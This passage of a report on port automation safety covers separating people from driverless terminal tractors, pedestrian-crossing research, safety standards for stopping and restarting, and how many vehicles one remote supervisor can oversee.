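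Visiting hauliers work for many different companies and may not know the port or speak the local language well. ECT keeps them on the land side of the stack. At Delta, where people still drive the straddle carriers that load the trucks, the haulier must leave the cab and stand beside it, in view of the carrier's driver. At Euromax, the haulier stands in a covered waiting area. Standing in view only helps if the carrier has a driver who is looking, so a terminal that automates its carriers would need something like the waiting area. At Felixstowe, a haulier involved in an incident with a driverless tractor should phone the port, leave the tractor alone and stay in the cab unless that is unsafe. The rules differ because they address different hazards, but a haulier who visits several ports has to remember which rule applies at each.

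When a vehicle breaks down, a mechanic has to enter a lane that the terminal wants to keep empty. ECT's breakdown crew needs no work permit for its daily repairs, but it does need one when it hands a fault to the maintenance department or an outside firm. During quick repairs, the crew therefore relies heavily on the secured area and on radio contact with the control room.

The same repair is harder to protect in mixed traffic. A supervisor can close a lane to the driverless tractors in software, but that won't stop a haulier's lorry. FleetPoint's *Port of Felixstowe expands autonomous truck fleet to 100* reports that the port's 5G network also lets the tractors coordinate with conventional vehicles. A human driver may still ignore a message, so the mechanic also needs a physical barrier, such as cones or a parked vehicle, or the terminal has to tow the tractor away first.

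Keeping people and driverless vehicles in a zone at separate times is harder across a shift change. If a controller closes a zone at the end of one shift and a colleague reopens it at the start of the next, the colleague has to know who is still inside. ECT's handbook has no specific procedure for this, but its rule for machines that staff have taken out of service allows only the person who shut the machine down, or that person's replacement, to release it for use. The rule is weaker when the replacement releases the machine, since they may not have seen who went in. A written list of names, or a personal lock that each worker removes on leaving, would be safer than a spoken handover.

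### How pedestrians behave near driverless port vehicles

Rules for mixed traffic work only if people follow them when they are busy or cannot see well. Che, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Safety in Automated Ports*, tested this in virtual reality, where a mistake does no harm. They recruited 33 people aged 20 to 28 from a university, 25 of them men. Most were postgraduates, and about 73% had a background in shipping or transport. None were port workers, because the researchers could not get access to any.

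Each participant wore a headset and crossed a 10-metre-wide road between container stacks while 11 driverless vehicles passed at a constant speed. The gaps between vehicles lasted from 3 to 8 seconds and generally grew longer, so participants who waited usually got a safer chance to cross. The vehicles were either large (9.5 metres long and 4.1 metres high) or small (5 metres long and 2 metres high). The researchers also varied the weather (sun, rain or fog), the time of day and whether a container blocked the view. In half of the eight scenarios, participants had 40 seconds to cross, with a visible countdown and a sound every 10 seconds. All 33 participants completed every scenario, for a total of 264 crossings.

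The researchers measured the gap each person accepted, how long they waited before the first step and how long they took to cross. They also measured post-encroachment time, which is the time between the pedestrian leaving the point of conflict and the vehicle reaching it. A short time means the vehicle came close to hitting the pedestrian. After each trial, participants rated the risk from 1 to 10.

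The table gives the estimated effect of each condition with the others held constant. A plus sign means a longer gap or time, and an asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level.

| Condition | Accepted gap | Waiting time | Post-encroachment time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | −0.135* | −0.152* | −0.163 |
| Large vehicles | +0.114* | +0.055 | −0.449 |
| Container blocking the view | +0.025 | +0.249* | −0.492* |
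| Fog | +0.091* | +0.060 | +0.371 |
| Rain | +0.119* | +0.083 | −0.121 |
| Night | +0.063* | +0.041 | −0.027 |

Che and colleagues do not state the scale of these numbers. The small margins of error suggest a logarithmic scale for gaps and waiting times. If so, time pressure made people accept gaps about 13% shorter and wait about 14% less, while large vehicles made them accept gaps about 12% longer. Post-encroachment time is probably in seconds, which would mean a blocked view reduced people's safety margin by about half a second.

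People compensated for rain, fog and darkness by choosing longer gaps. When a container blocked their view, they waited longer but did not choose significantly longer gaps, and they ended up closer to the next vehicle. The researchers' explanation is that fog affects everyone's view equally and makes everyone careful, while a container can hide a pedestrian and a vehicle from each other until the last moment. None of these conditions significantly affected how long people took to cross once they had started.

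Some of the paper's conclusions are stronger than its results support. In the discussion, the researchers write that time pressure reduced post-encroachment time, but their model shows no significant effect (p = 0.335). The result for blocked views is only just significant (p = 0.043), and each model tests 22 factors, so about one would appear significant by chance even if none had an effect.

The blocked-view result may also partly reflect how the researchers programmed the vehicles. A vehicle began to brake when a pedestrian came within a set distance, which ranged from 9 metres on a sunny day to 5 metres on a foggy night. Where a container stood beside the road, the researchers halved the width of the vehicle's sideways detection zone. The vehicle therefore braked later for people who stepped out from behind the container, which would reduce the safety margin whatever those people did.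 The researchers based the braking distances on how far away participants could read a printed chart. This is a poor guide to how far away a tractor with lidar can detect people, because lidar does not need daylight.

The study covered only eight of the 48 possible combinations of conditions, so it cannot show whether hurrying is worse when the view is blocked. It also included no human-driven vehicles, so it offers no evidence on whether driverless vehicles are more or less dangerous than human-driven ones. Its most useful finding for ports is that people in a hurry accept shorter gaps. A terminal that relies on pedestrians to be careful should expect them to be less careful when a ship is running late.

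The vehicles can block people's view of other traffic. *Occlusion-induced risk and interventions in pedestrian-autonomous truck interactions on multi-lane roads* (2026) describes a virtual-reality experiment in which 54 people crossed a road without traffic signals. A driverless truck in the near lane made it harder for them to notice vehicles in the far lane. Of the three warnings tested, a projected signal worked better overall than a sound or a display that took account of surrounding traffic. The experiment was set on a road, but a port tractor with a container on its trailer blocks just as much of the view. Felixstowe's ban on overtaking should prevent one kind of accident this could cause, in which a lorry emerges from behind a tractor.

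Che and colleagues recommend physical separation wherever possible. For shared areas, they suggest cameras at blind corners, devices that transmit each worker's position to the vehicles, and extra time in the schedule so that people have less reason to rush. They also recommend giving pedestrians priority at marked crossings. Felixstowe requires all traffic to give way to the tractors, but this rule applies to drivers, so a port could adopt both rules provided everyone knows which one applies at each crossing.

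### Are human drivers the right comparison?

There is a serious safety argument for mixed traffic. Heavy vehicles with human drivers already kill and injure people who work in ports. If driverless tractors cause less harm in the same lanes, replacing the drivers makes a port safer even without a fence. A ban on mixed traffic would then keep the more dangerous vehicles in use in every port without room for a closed zone.

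Official figures support the claim that ports are dangerous. *Marine Terminals and Port Operations*, from the CDC, the US public health agency, reports that 15.9 of every 100,000 workers in this field died from injuries each year between 2011 and 2017, five times the rate for the whole US workforce. The rate covers every kind of fatal injury, including falls. *Longshoring and Marine Terminals*, from OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, summarizes 42 incidents in which longshore workers died. Vehicles that struck or ran over workers were the most frequent cause, but the summaries do not show how often such deaths occur.

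British figures are harder to use. Backhouse Jones' *HSE workplace transport statistics highlight need for better site safety* (2026) reports that moving vehicles struck and killed 24 workers in 2025/26, but this covers all industries. Che and colleagues write that transport accounts for over 30% of accidents in UK ports, citing HSE and HSENI. They seem to mean HSE's *Workplace transport in ports and docks* and HSENI's bulletin, but neither contains the figure, so it is not a reliable baseline.

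A fair comparison needs the number of collisions and injuries that tractors with human drivers cause per kilometre, per hour or per container moved, preferably on the same routes. None of these sources provides it. Injury rates by occupation are not a substitute, because they group injuries by the victim's job rather than by what caused them. In the Pacific Maritime Association's figures, tractor drivers have an injury rate of 2.29, slightly below the longshore average. A driverless tractor removes that risk to the driver, but the rate does not measure how often tractors hit lashers or mechanics.

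People who argue for replacing drivers often point to driver error. In a briefing on Britain's new law for automated vehicles, the law firm HFW (2024) attributes 88% of British road collisions to human error. Collisions caused by drink driving and speeding on public roads are a weak guide to the risks in a port with a 20 mph limit. The percentage also leaves out the errors that driverless vehicles would add and the accidents that human drivers avoid. Many human drivers remain in mixed traffic, so automation would not remove all human error there.

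Driverless carriers would clearly make some deaths less likely. OSHA's *Traffic Safety in Marine Terminals* describes a straddle carrier operator who drove fast with a loaded container raised near the top of the machine and died when it tipped over on a curve. Software can limit a carrier's speed when its load is raised, and a driverless carrier has no operator on board to be killed if it tips over. Driverless carriers provide this benefit in fenced zones too, so it does not depend on mixed traffic.

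The main objection is that human drivers may be the wrong standard for safety. A new terminal can choose between mixed traffic and a closed AGV area, so it should compare the two. An old port with narrow roads may have no such choice, and for that port a comparison with its present drivers is reasonable. Even if its driverless vehicles are safer than those drivers, the port should still take cheaper precautions, such as fencing off some routes, moving twist-lock work or closing lanes during repairs.

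A lower average collision rate can also conceal a shift in risk from one group to another. If driverless tractors have fewer collisions overall but are worse at detecting a crouching mechanic, the port becomes safer for hauliers but more dangerous for mechanics. Safety figures also depend on how the port classifies accidents. A haulier who fails to give way to a tractor at Felixstowe has made a human error, but has also broken a rule that the port introduced with the tractors. If the port blames every such collision on the haulier, the tractors' safety record will understate the risk of the system as a whole.

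Splash247's *Felixstowe readies for autonomous trucks* reports that 15 tractors at Laem Chabang had handled over 334,000 twenty-foot units with no separation from other traffic. This is substantial experience, and it shows that the system can do the work. Assessing its safety would also require counts of collisions and near misses, both for these tractors and for trucks with drivers.

Felixstowe is well placed to provide the missing comparison because both kinds of tractor work there in large numbers. The port could publish collisions, injuries and near misses per container moved for each kind, on matching routes, with separate figures for people on foot. The union Unite has already raised safety concerns there. It did not specify them to Truck & Driver's *Port of Felixstowe doubles down on autonomous trucks* (2025), but said that the port had responded and that talks were continuing.

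## Stopping safely without a driver

A driverless tractor in a shared lane protects people mainly by stopping in time. Engineers distinguish four things that look similar from the roadside. Obstacle avoidance is part of ordinary driving. A protective stop happens when a safety system halts the vehicle without waiting for a person. An emergency stop begins when someone presses a button. The minimal risk condition is the state, usually a standstill, that a vehicle reaches when it cannot continue safely. These depend on different equipment, so a tractor can perform well on one but not on the others.

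### What each kind of stop depends on

Obstacle avoidance uses all of the vehicle's sensors and its main driving computer. According to Fernride's *Keeping Your Terminal Safe While Automating Operations*, the sensors detect a vehicle, person or object early, the software assesses the risk, and the tractor slows down, changes its route or stops. It uses its ordinary brakes and usually applies them gently.

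A protective stop needs a separate protective device. ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), the international standard for driverless industrial trucks, better known as ISO 3691-4, defines two. A bumper sends a stop signal when it touches something. A "virtual bumper" senses objects without contact, typically with a laser scanner, and can also slow or redirect the vehicle. A contact bumper is little help on a loaded port tractor at normal speed, because the tractor travels several more metres after contact.

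The signal goes to a safety controller, which overrides the driving computer and applies the brakes. ANSI's *ISO 3691-4:2023*, a summary by the American standards body, adds that the brakes must work when the power fails and come on automatically when the vehicle loses control of its speed or steering. Many heavy vehicles meet the first requirement with springs that apply the brakes unless air pressure holds them off, so the vehicle stops if the pressure drops.

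An emergency stop depends on a person noticing the danger and being able to reach a button. Machinery standards treat it as a complement to other protection, not the main way to reduce risk, according to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026). The standards define three categories of stop. Category 0 cuts the power at once, category 1 brakes under control and then cuts the power, and category 2 brakes under control but leaves the power on. Category 1 often suits a loaded tractor better than category 0 because a controlled stop is less likely to shift the container or make the trailer swing out. Unlike a button on the vehicle, a button in the control room also needs a working radio link.

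Reaching the minimal risk condition can involve more of the vehicle's systems than any other part of stopping safely. If the vehicle only has to stop where it is, the brakes may be enough. If it has to leave a junction first, it also needs steering, a known position and sensors that can detect whether the way is clear.

| | What starts it | What has to work |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle avoidance | The driving software | Main sensors, driving computer, steering, ordinary brakes |
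| Protective stop | A protective device | Safety sensor, safety controller, brakes |
| Emergency stop | A person | The person, the button, its wire or radio link, brakes |
| Minimal risk condition | A fault, or the edge of the operating domain | Brakes at least, often also steering, sensors and positioning |

### How reliable a safety function has to be

Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on its control system working correctly. The main machinery standard for it, ISO 13849, grades each safety function from performance level a, the lowest, to e, the highest. A designer determines the required level by assessing how badly the hazard could injure someone, how often people are exposed to it and whether they could get out of the way.

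ISO 3691-4 sets safety requirements for driverless trucks. TÜV Rheinland's *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021) counts 27 safety functions in the 2020 edition, each with a minimum performance level. Detecting people and controlling the brakes both require level d, while controlling the parking brake requires only the lower level b.

At level d, a safety function may fail dangerously between once every million hours and once every ten million hours, according to the figures that Certifico reproduces from the standard. If a port ran 100 tractors for 6,000 hours a year each, the person-detection function would fail dangerously somewhere in the fleet between about once every 20 months and once every 17 years. Such a failure injures someone only if a person needs the protection before the system or a mechanic detects the fault.

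To reach level d, designers consider the arrangement of the channels, how long components last before they fail dangerously, what share of dangerous faults the system detects itself, and how well it resists a single cause that disables several components. The last is easy to neglect. Two identical lidars protect against one of them breaking, but the same spray of dirty water can block both. A lidar and a radar are less likely to fail together.

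DGUV's *Automated driving vehicles on company premises* (2026) is guidance from the German accident insurers that covers harbour loading areas. It calls for at least two reliable pieces of information at each level of the system, and for level d, or an equivalent, in both perception and motion planning.

A scanner can run for years without an electronic fault and still miss a dark coat on wet asphalt, so its performance level does not show how well it detects obstacles. DGUV therefore asks operators to define the obstacles they expect and to consider surface and reflection as well as size. These obstacles include a person lying on the ground, who may be less than 40 centimetres high according to the guidance's table. Another standard, ISO 21448, deals with this kind of weakness, in which a system works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation.

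### Why learned perception needs a simpler layer beneath it

Modern driving software often recognises objects with a neural network, which learns from examples. The network can distinguish a mechanic from a traffic cone and predict that the mechanic will move. But its errors are hard to express as failures per hour because they depend on what is in front of the vehicle. If its training examples included no lashers carrying long rods, it may misjudge one every time.

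A safety layer can be much simpler than the learned system that drives the vehicle. It monitors a predefined zone ahead of the vehicle, which grows with speed, and stops the vehicle if anything solid enters that zone, without having to identify the object. Engineers can test it with standard objects, calculate its hardware failure rate and show that the driving software cannot switch it off. The learned system plans the route and normally slows the vehicle well before the zone reaches anyone, but if it makes a mistake, the safety layer still brakes.

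DGUV's guidance recommends using conventional solutions where they exist and having the system check an AI component's decisions, for example against redundant channels. It also requires that the component not impair the vehicle's safety behaviour.

A simple layer cannot distinguish a plastic bag from a child, so it stops for both, as ECT's first vehicles stopped for gulls. It also protects people only as far away as it can reliably detect them. ANSI's summary says the brakes must be able to stop the truck within that range. A port that wants faster tractors therefore needs a longer certified detection range, better brakes or both, and improving only the neural network is not enough.

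### Where ISO 3691-4 fits a port and where it doesn't

ISO 13849 is a general standard, so it applies to the safety controls of a port tractor as well as those of a press. ISO 3691-4 is more specific and fits some port vehicles better than others. It lists the automated guided vehicle as an example of a driverless truck, and it assumes a defined operating zone, which describes the fenced area at ECT fairly well.

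The standard fits a tractor in mixed traffic less well. It excludes remotely controlled trucks, which it does not regard as driverless, so it offers little guidance for when a remote driver is steering. It has no safety requirements for towed trailers, although pulling trailers is a terminal tractor's main job. It also does not cover the additional hazards of public zones, which are places open to people without specific training or awareness. Felixstowe trains its visiting hauliers, so its lanes probably do not count as public zones, but a port that let in untrained drivers would find that harder to argue.

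TÜV Rheinland points out that the 2020 edition requires the truck to stop before it hits a stationary person but does not cover people who step sideways into its path. That excludes a port worker who steps out from behind a container. Under the standard, normal outdoor temperatures go down to −20°C, and severe conditions need an extra assessment.

DGUV offers its guidance as a basis for the wider risk assessment when driverless trucks work in mixed or crossing traffic. If a vehicle cannot detect fog or a slippery surface itself, DGUV wants someone or something else to inform it, or the site to reduce speeds or shut down. A control room is useful here because a supervisor who lowers the speed limit when rain starts makes later stops safer without having to react to any of them.

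### The Fernride and Embotech certificates

Fernride and Embotech, a Swiss company whose system drives the tractors at Maasvlakte II, have both obtained certificates from TÜV SÜD, but the certificates differ in scope.

Fernride's safety assessment came in stages. In the first, completed in November 2024, TÜV SÜD reviewed design documents, according to Fernride (2024): the hazard and risk analyses, the safety concept, the specifications of the safety functions and the plan for validating them.

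The two companies described the second stage, in July 2025, differently. Fernride (2025) announced that its platform, including the vehicle, sensors, computers and software, met EU standards for safety, cybersecurity and reliability. TÜV SÜD listed a hazard analysis, a functional safety concept under ISO 13849, a validation strategy and a cybersecurity concept, with validation in real surroundings still to come. TÜV SÜD's account is the better guide to what it had examined, and an assessor can approve a strategy for testing the brakes, for example, before the tests are done.

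Terberg (2026), which builds the tractors, reports that Embotech's system received both TÜV SÜD's certificate and CE marking in late 2025. The certificate covers functional safety, electrical safety, electromagnetic compatibility and cybersecurity, according to EVMagz. Embotech says the tests confirmed that the system's perception and hardware are redundant. It also says the system does not rely on external sensors or remote servers, which matters because a protective stop should still work when the network is down.

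Neither certificate covers a particular terminal. A manufacturer assesses the vehicle for its intended use, and the port then has to assess its own lanes, crossings, cranes and visitors. Terberg says the tests at Maasvlakte II took place in mixed traffic under controlled conditions, but it gives no stopping distances or counts of unnecessary stops.

The number of hazards a supplier has analysed doesn't help much in comparing systems either. Osborne (2025) reports in *Outrider safety system for self-driving terminal tractors passes TÜV SÜD assessment* that the American company Outrider analysed more than 200,000 hazards and has fourteen safety mechanisms for its yard tractors. Fernride listed 5,000 risks and ten safety functions. The companies probably divided up the same kinds of accident differently, since Outrider's yards are surely not forty times as dangerous.

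### How far a tractor travels before it stops

The distance a vehicle needs to stop has two parts. During the response time t, it continues at its speed v. It then brakes at a deceleration a. The total distance is

d = v × t + v² ÷ (2 × a)

The figures in this example are illustrative, not measurements from any port. A tractor travelling at 25 km/h (6.94 m/s) brakes at 2.5 m/s². An onboard safety system responds in 0.5 seconds, while a remote supervisor takes a total of 2.2 seconds to see the danger and send a stop command.

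| | Onboard stop | Remote stop |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | 0.5 s | 2.2 s |
| Distance before braking | 3.5 m | 15.3 m |
| Braking distance | 9.6 m | 9.6 m |
| Total | 13.1 m | 24.9 m |

The danger is greater than the difference of about 12 metres suggests. If someone is standing 14 metres ahead, the onboard system stops the tractor just short of them. With the remote stop, the tractor reaches them before it begins to brake and hits them at 25 km/h. To stop remotely within the same 13 metres, the tractor would have to travel at about 15 km/h.

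The 2.2 seconds could consist of 0.3 seconds for the video to arrive, 1.3 for the supervisor to notice the problem and press the button, 0.1 for the command to travel back and 0.5 for the vehicle to respond. This is optimistic because it assumes that the supervisor is already looking at the right tractor. If the supervisor is watching a different one and takes another five seconds to look up, the tractor travels almost 35 metres further and needs about 60 metres in total to stop.

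Stopping distance also depends on the brakes and the road surface. If rain or a slope halves the deceleration, the onboard stop takes nearly 23 metres. At Felixstowe's 20 mph limit, a tractor with the illustration's brakes and response time would need about 20 metres. The port's 8-metre rule for lorries that pull in ahead therefore works only if the lorry keeps moving or the tractor is going slowly.

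A port should therefore not count a remote supervisor as protection against a person who steps into the lane. The vehicle has to deal with that alone. A supervisor can still prevent accidents that take longer to develop, for example by closing a lane when lashers start to gather beside it, or by stopping a tractor that is heading for a spill its sensors cannot recognise. The supervisor has to act while the tractor is still at least 25 metres from the hazard, and preferably much further. Majstorović and colleagues describe a form of remote monitoring in which the supervisor can influence the driving only by triggering emergency braking or a minimal risk manoeuvre.

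### Late pictures and lost connections

A remote operator always sees video with a delay, because the system has to capture and compress each image, send it over the network, then unpack and display it. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, a tractor at 25 km/h is about 2 metres further on than it appears. People can partly adapt to a constant delay, but a varying one is harder because the same movement of the steering wheel seems to take effect sooner at some times than at others.

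A frozen picture may be more dangerous than a blank one because the operator has no reason to suspect a fault. A ten-second-old image of an empty lane looks the same as a live one. The system should time-stamp every image and warn the operator, or stop the vehicle, when the images are too old.

Engineers use a watchdog timer to detect a lost connection. The control station sends the vehicle a short message at regular intervals. Each valid message resets a timer on board, and if the timer runs out, the vehicle begins to stop without a command. Similarly, EU machinery rules already require a machine under wireless control to stop automatically when it no longer receives the correct signal (Lundteigen, 2026, *Machine Safety*).

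The timer adds to the stopping distance. If it runs for 0.3 seconds and the vehicle then takes its usual 0.5 seconds to respond, the tractor in the illustration travels about 15 metres after the last valid message. A shorter timer reduces this distance but stops the vehicle at every brief gap in the signal. A watchdog detects only missing messages, so the timer keeps resetting if the operator has fainted but the connection still works, or if the video has frozen but the control messages continue.

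How a tractor should respond to a network failure depends on who was driving it. A remotely driven tractor must act at once because it has lost its driver. A self-driving tractor has lost only its supervisor and could finish its current move or go to a waiting place, since its sensors, brakes and driving computer still work. If every tractor instead brakes as soon as the network fails, dozens will be left standing wherever they happened to be in the port.

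For remote driving, Majstorović and colleagues describe a method called the free corridor. The system calculates the strip of ground the vehicle would cover if it lost the connection now and braked, and the operator drives so that this strip stays empty. It's a sensible precaution for a slow tractor, but the operator can keep the strip clear only of things that are visible and fairly predictable.

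### Remote driving only where the vehicle can save itself

Operators tend to measure the network to decide where remote driving is possible. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, argue that this is the wrong criterion for safety. A connection depends on masts, obstacles and other users that the vehicle's maker does not control, so no one can fully guarantee it, and even a very good network will sometimes fail at a bad moment.

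In their example, a self-driving car reaches roadworks, which lie outside its operating domain, so it calls a remote operator, who starts guiding it through. Halfway along, the connection fails. If the car falls back on its own driving system, its behavior is unpredictable, because that system was not designed for roadworks. It might hit a worker, or brake so hard that the car behind runs into it.

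Brettin and colleagues propose a different boundary, allowing remote driving and remote assistance only where the vehicle can perform a suitable minimal risk manoeuvre without the connection. Losing the connection is then only a nuisance. The vehicle may perform the manoeuvre with a dedicated system for bringing it to an acceptable stop. Such a system could work in places where the normal driving software cannot complete a trip, because finding a good place to stop is easier than driving through. Where the vehicle cannot perform the manoeuvre without the connection, remote operation poses an unreasonable risk even if the network has never failed there.

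The paper rules out braking in a straight line as a general solution. In earlier simulations by some of the same researchers, a remotely driven car that braked this way on an urban road could cause a rear-end collision, even when it slowed no more sharply than a human driver would. The paper also cites a British guideline, BSI Flex 1886, which requires vehicles to be able to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre using onboard systems when the link fails. According to the guideline, a straight-line stop may not be low-risk in many situations.

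The proposal would limit remote operation to places the fallback system can handle. It is also still a concept. Brettin and colleagues work through a use case but do not test a vehicle, and they leave the design of the stopping system to others. One existing standard, ISO 23793-1, makes the manoeuvre a function of the automated driving system itself rather than of a dedicated system.

They wrote about public roads. Stopping safely is easier in a port, where speeds are lower and the port chooses who may enter and can tell lorry drivers to keep their distance. On a wide, straight lane, braking on the spot may be acceptable. The principle still applies to the fallen container described earlier, where a remote operator takes a tractor along a path outside its operating domain. The port should know beforehand where the tractor could stop along that path, because the connection may fail even while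 the operator is watching closely.

### When a standing vehicle is dangerous

SAE defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. A vehicle can reach this condition without reaching what Brettin and colleagues call a safe state, in which the remaining risk is acceptable. DGUV's definition of a safe condition also requires more than a standstill. Dangerous movements must have stopped, and the vehicle must obstruct people and traffic as little as possible.

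Vehicles are supposed to stand still under a quay crane, but a stop there becomes dangerous when the crane's movements and the vehicle's are not coordinated. If a tractor stops a metre short while a container is being lowered, the container may strike it, and a mechanic who walks up to investigate is then beneath a suspended load. Restarting can be worse if the crane is still attached to the container on the trailer. Embotech's trials at Wilhelmshaven included exact positioning under quay cranes and work with a rail crane, according to Container News' *Embotech and EUROGATE complete pilot of autonomous terminal truck*. Accurate positioning prevents some of these situations. In the others, the crane's operator or control system has to be alerted to the vehicle's fault and hold the load before anyone approaches.

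A train takes far longer to stop than a tractor, so a tractor that stops on a rail crossing is at risk of being hit. The tractors at Maasvlakte II will serve the rail terminal, and the pilot in EIN Presswire's *EUROGATE and Embotech Launch Second Autonomous Terminal Tractor Pilot in Hamburg* also runs between a rail terminal and the container yard. Where such a route crosses a track, the best protection is to let a tractor enter only if there is room on the far side for its whole length, including the trailer. If the tractor develops a minor fault while on the track, it should drive clear before it stops. But if it loses its steering, or a person is standing in front of it, it must brake where it is. Someone then has to stop any approaching train, so the port needs a direct link between the vehicle's alarm and whoever controls rail traffic.

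A tractor stopped in a fire lane does harm only if there is a fire while it is there, so the risk depends partly on how long it waits for help. The software can let tractors drive through fire lanes but never wait in them. If a tractor breaks down in one anyway, it should go to the top of the recovery list, and the port's fire service should know that the lane is blocked.

The most common of these dangers is probably a truck with a human driver close behind. If both vehicles are travelling at 25 km/h and brake equally hard, and the truck driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the truck needs a gap of more than 10 metres to avoid a collision. The driver has even less warning if the tractor has already stopped just beyond a blind corner, perhaps at night. Bright hazard lights and rules on following distance help, and the control system can keep other driverless vehicles away.

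A driverless vehicle has to stop immediately, even in a bad place, if a person is in the way or it has lost control of its steering or brakes. If it has lost a spare sensor or its connection to the control room, it usually has time to choose where to stop. Terminals can prepare for these less urgent stops by marking zones on the vehicles' map where they must not stop voluntarily. Vehicle software cannot make every location suitable for an immediate stop, so terminals have to prepare for those through the layout of the site and through procedures agreed with crane operators, rail staff and the fire service.

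### Who may authorise a restart

ISO 3691-4 defines an automatic restart as one that happens without outside input, and only after the conditions that stopped the truck have cleared. Automatic restarts are usually reasonable for ordinary obstacle avoidance. A tractor that has waited for a lorry to pass can continue when its sensors show a clear lane, and a supervisor who had to approve every restart of this kind would soon do so without looking. DGUV also requires that obstacle detection stay active while the vehicle is standing, and that the vehicle not move off if something is in its intended path.

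The standard restricts automatic restarts in some places. According to TÜV Rheinland's extract from the 2020 edition, a truck that has to switch off its person detection, for example because it drives close to a structure, may travel at no more than 0.3 metres per second there. It may restart by itself only if there is more than half a metre of clearance on at least one side or in front, which gives a person room to move away, and a risk assessment finds this acceptable.

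After an emergency stop, the vehicle should wait for a person to restart it, because the sensors may not have detected the reason someone pressed the button. Releasing the button should allow a restart but not trigger one, because a machine must not start unexpectedly. Control room staff then have to speak to the person who pressed the button, or send someone to look if that person has left. A supervisor who sees a clear lane on the screen and assumes a false alarm may be overlooking a mechanic between the tractor and its trailer.

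When a fault has brought a vehicle to a minimal risk condition, the fault may be in the sensors it uses to monitor the lane. Brettin and colleagues report that German rules for automated vehicles on public roads require a remote operator to assess the situation after a minimal risk manoeuvre. A port could sensibly do the same. The operator should have evidence that does not come from the suspect sensor, such as footage from a fixed camera or a yard attendant's report. If neither is available, the vehicle should stay where it is until someone arrives.

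After people have worked in an area they do not normally enter, DGUV allows maintenance mode to end only once everyone is out, the entrances are closed and someone outside has manually authorised it. This rule works well in a fenced area, but in mixed traffic there is no entrance to close, so a port would have to rely on a list of names or on personal locks, as at a shift change.

Authority to restart a stopped vehicle is best divided. The yard attendant confirms that people are clear, the crane operator or rail controller releases the vehicle if a load or train is involved, and the remote supervisor gives the command to move. The vehicle's protective stop can still override that command. If a tractor has only lost its signal in an empty lane, the supervisor can restart it alone.

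Network failures strain this arrangement the most. If 30 tractors stop at once, the supervisor faces 30 requests while the ship waits. Releasing the tractors in small groups and checking each one before it moves is safer than restarting them all with a single button, even though the button would be faster, because drivers of other vehicles may have got out to look and mechanics may have started to help. The first groups released are the tractors that block a crossing or a fire lane.

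## How many vehicles one person can supervise

The supervision ratio is the number of vehicles assigned to one remote supervisor, so 1:4 means one person for four vehicles. Suppliers advertise it because it largely determines how much labour a terminal saves by taking drivers out of the cabs. Supervisors at two terminals with the same ratio can still have very different jobs. A person who only answers vehicles' requests for help can serve many more of them than a person who has to spot dangers the vehicles miss.

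### Planned, staffed and peak ratios

The planned ratio is the number of vehicles per supervisor that a supplier or terminal designs for. The staffed ratio is the number of vehicles running at a given moment divided by the number of supervisors on duty. The peak ratio is the number of vehicles that could depend on one person at the worst moment of the shift.

A terminal that runs 12 tractors with three supervisors has a planned ratio of 1:4. When one supervisor takes a break, the staffed ratio becomes 1:6. If a second supervisor then spends ten minutes driving a stuck tractor remotely, the third must supervise the other 11. These ratios cover only the supervisors on shift, and the terminal has to employ more. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, so each post needs at least 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before holidays and sickness.

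In July 2025, Fernride advertised a ratio of 1:4 but had only three tractors at Muuga for one person to supervise. According to FreightWaves, it was aiming for 1:6 in 2026 and 1:8 by 2027. Its next step over the coming year, however, was two people for six trucks, with work around the clock. That is still 1:3, although two people can cover for each other. No higher ratio has since been publicly reported as achieved at Muuga.

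### Why yard cranes are an easier case

Singapore's port operator, PSA, has reported a higher ratio, but for cranes. *PSA makes waves in the future of maritime operations* (2022), from IMDA, the country's telecoms and media regulator, describes a trial at the Pasir Panjang Terminal in which the number of automated rubber-tyred yard cranes per remote operator rose from three to six.

The trial was mainly a test of a 5G network. Most cranes of this type send video through fibre cables, which restrict their movement. The wireless link had to carry at least 105 megabits per second from the cranes with a delay of 50 milliseconds, and it reached 140 megabits per second with a shorter delay. Engineers had to place the antennas carefully around the steel containers, and coverage could change whenever the stacks did. IMDA does not report how long anyone worked at 1:6, or whether errors or waiting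 times increased, so the result is better evidence about the network than about the operators.

Even if operators coped well, the ratio would not apply to tractors. A yard crane works in one block of containers and repeats a few kinds of movement, so its software can determine in advance when the crane will need a person. ABB supplied crane automation to HHLA's largest terminal in Hamburg. According to the company, when a crane will need help with a visiting truck, the system sends the job to a remote operator before the crane reaches its holding position, so the crane normally doesn't have to stop and wait.

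A tractor usually signals for help because something unexpected has happened, and by then it has often stopped. The operator has to find out what is wrong before acting. A waiting tractor can also hold up everyone in the lane, whereas a waiting crane holds up its own block. Tractors that signal before they have to stop, as in Wolf and colleagues' design, would gain some of the crane's advantage.

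### Neglect time, interaction time and fan-out

Researchers at Brigham Young University in Utah developed the basic arithmetic for one person and several robots in the early 2000s. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define neglect time as how long a robot can work without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is roughly how long a person needs to get it working properly again. The number of robots one person can operate at once is the fan-out:

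fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

If a tractor runs for 20 minutes between requests and each request takes two minutes, the fan-out is 22 ÷ 2, or 11.

The formula suggests raising the ratio by making the vehicle more independent or by making it quicker to help, but either can backfire. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a slower robot has a longer neglect time because it takes longer to reach its next problem. A cleverer robot may need instructions so elaborate that giving them takes more time than the robot saves.

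Interaction time also depends on the size of the fleet. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* divides interaction time into choosing which robot to help, relearning that robot's situation, working out a solution and entering the command. Choosing takes longer when there are more robots, and relearning takes longer when the problems are more varied. A supervisor who takes two minutes per request with three tractors may therefore take longer with eight.

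Olsen and Wood measured how many simulated robots one person could keep active in a maze search. Eight people competed for cash prizes, each with 18 robots available. With the most capable robots, an average of 5.1 were active at once when obstacles filled 35% of the maze, and 9.1 when obstacles filled 22%. On a smaller display that forced people to scroll, the average in the denser maze fell from 5.1 to 4.0. The average also fell when the robots were faster, since they ran into trouble sooner. A port that measures a high ratio of vehicles to supervisors on a quiet route to the rail terminal should expect a lower one on a crowded quay, even with the same tractors and staff.

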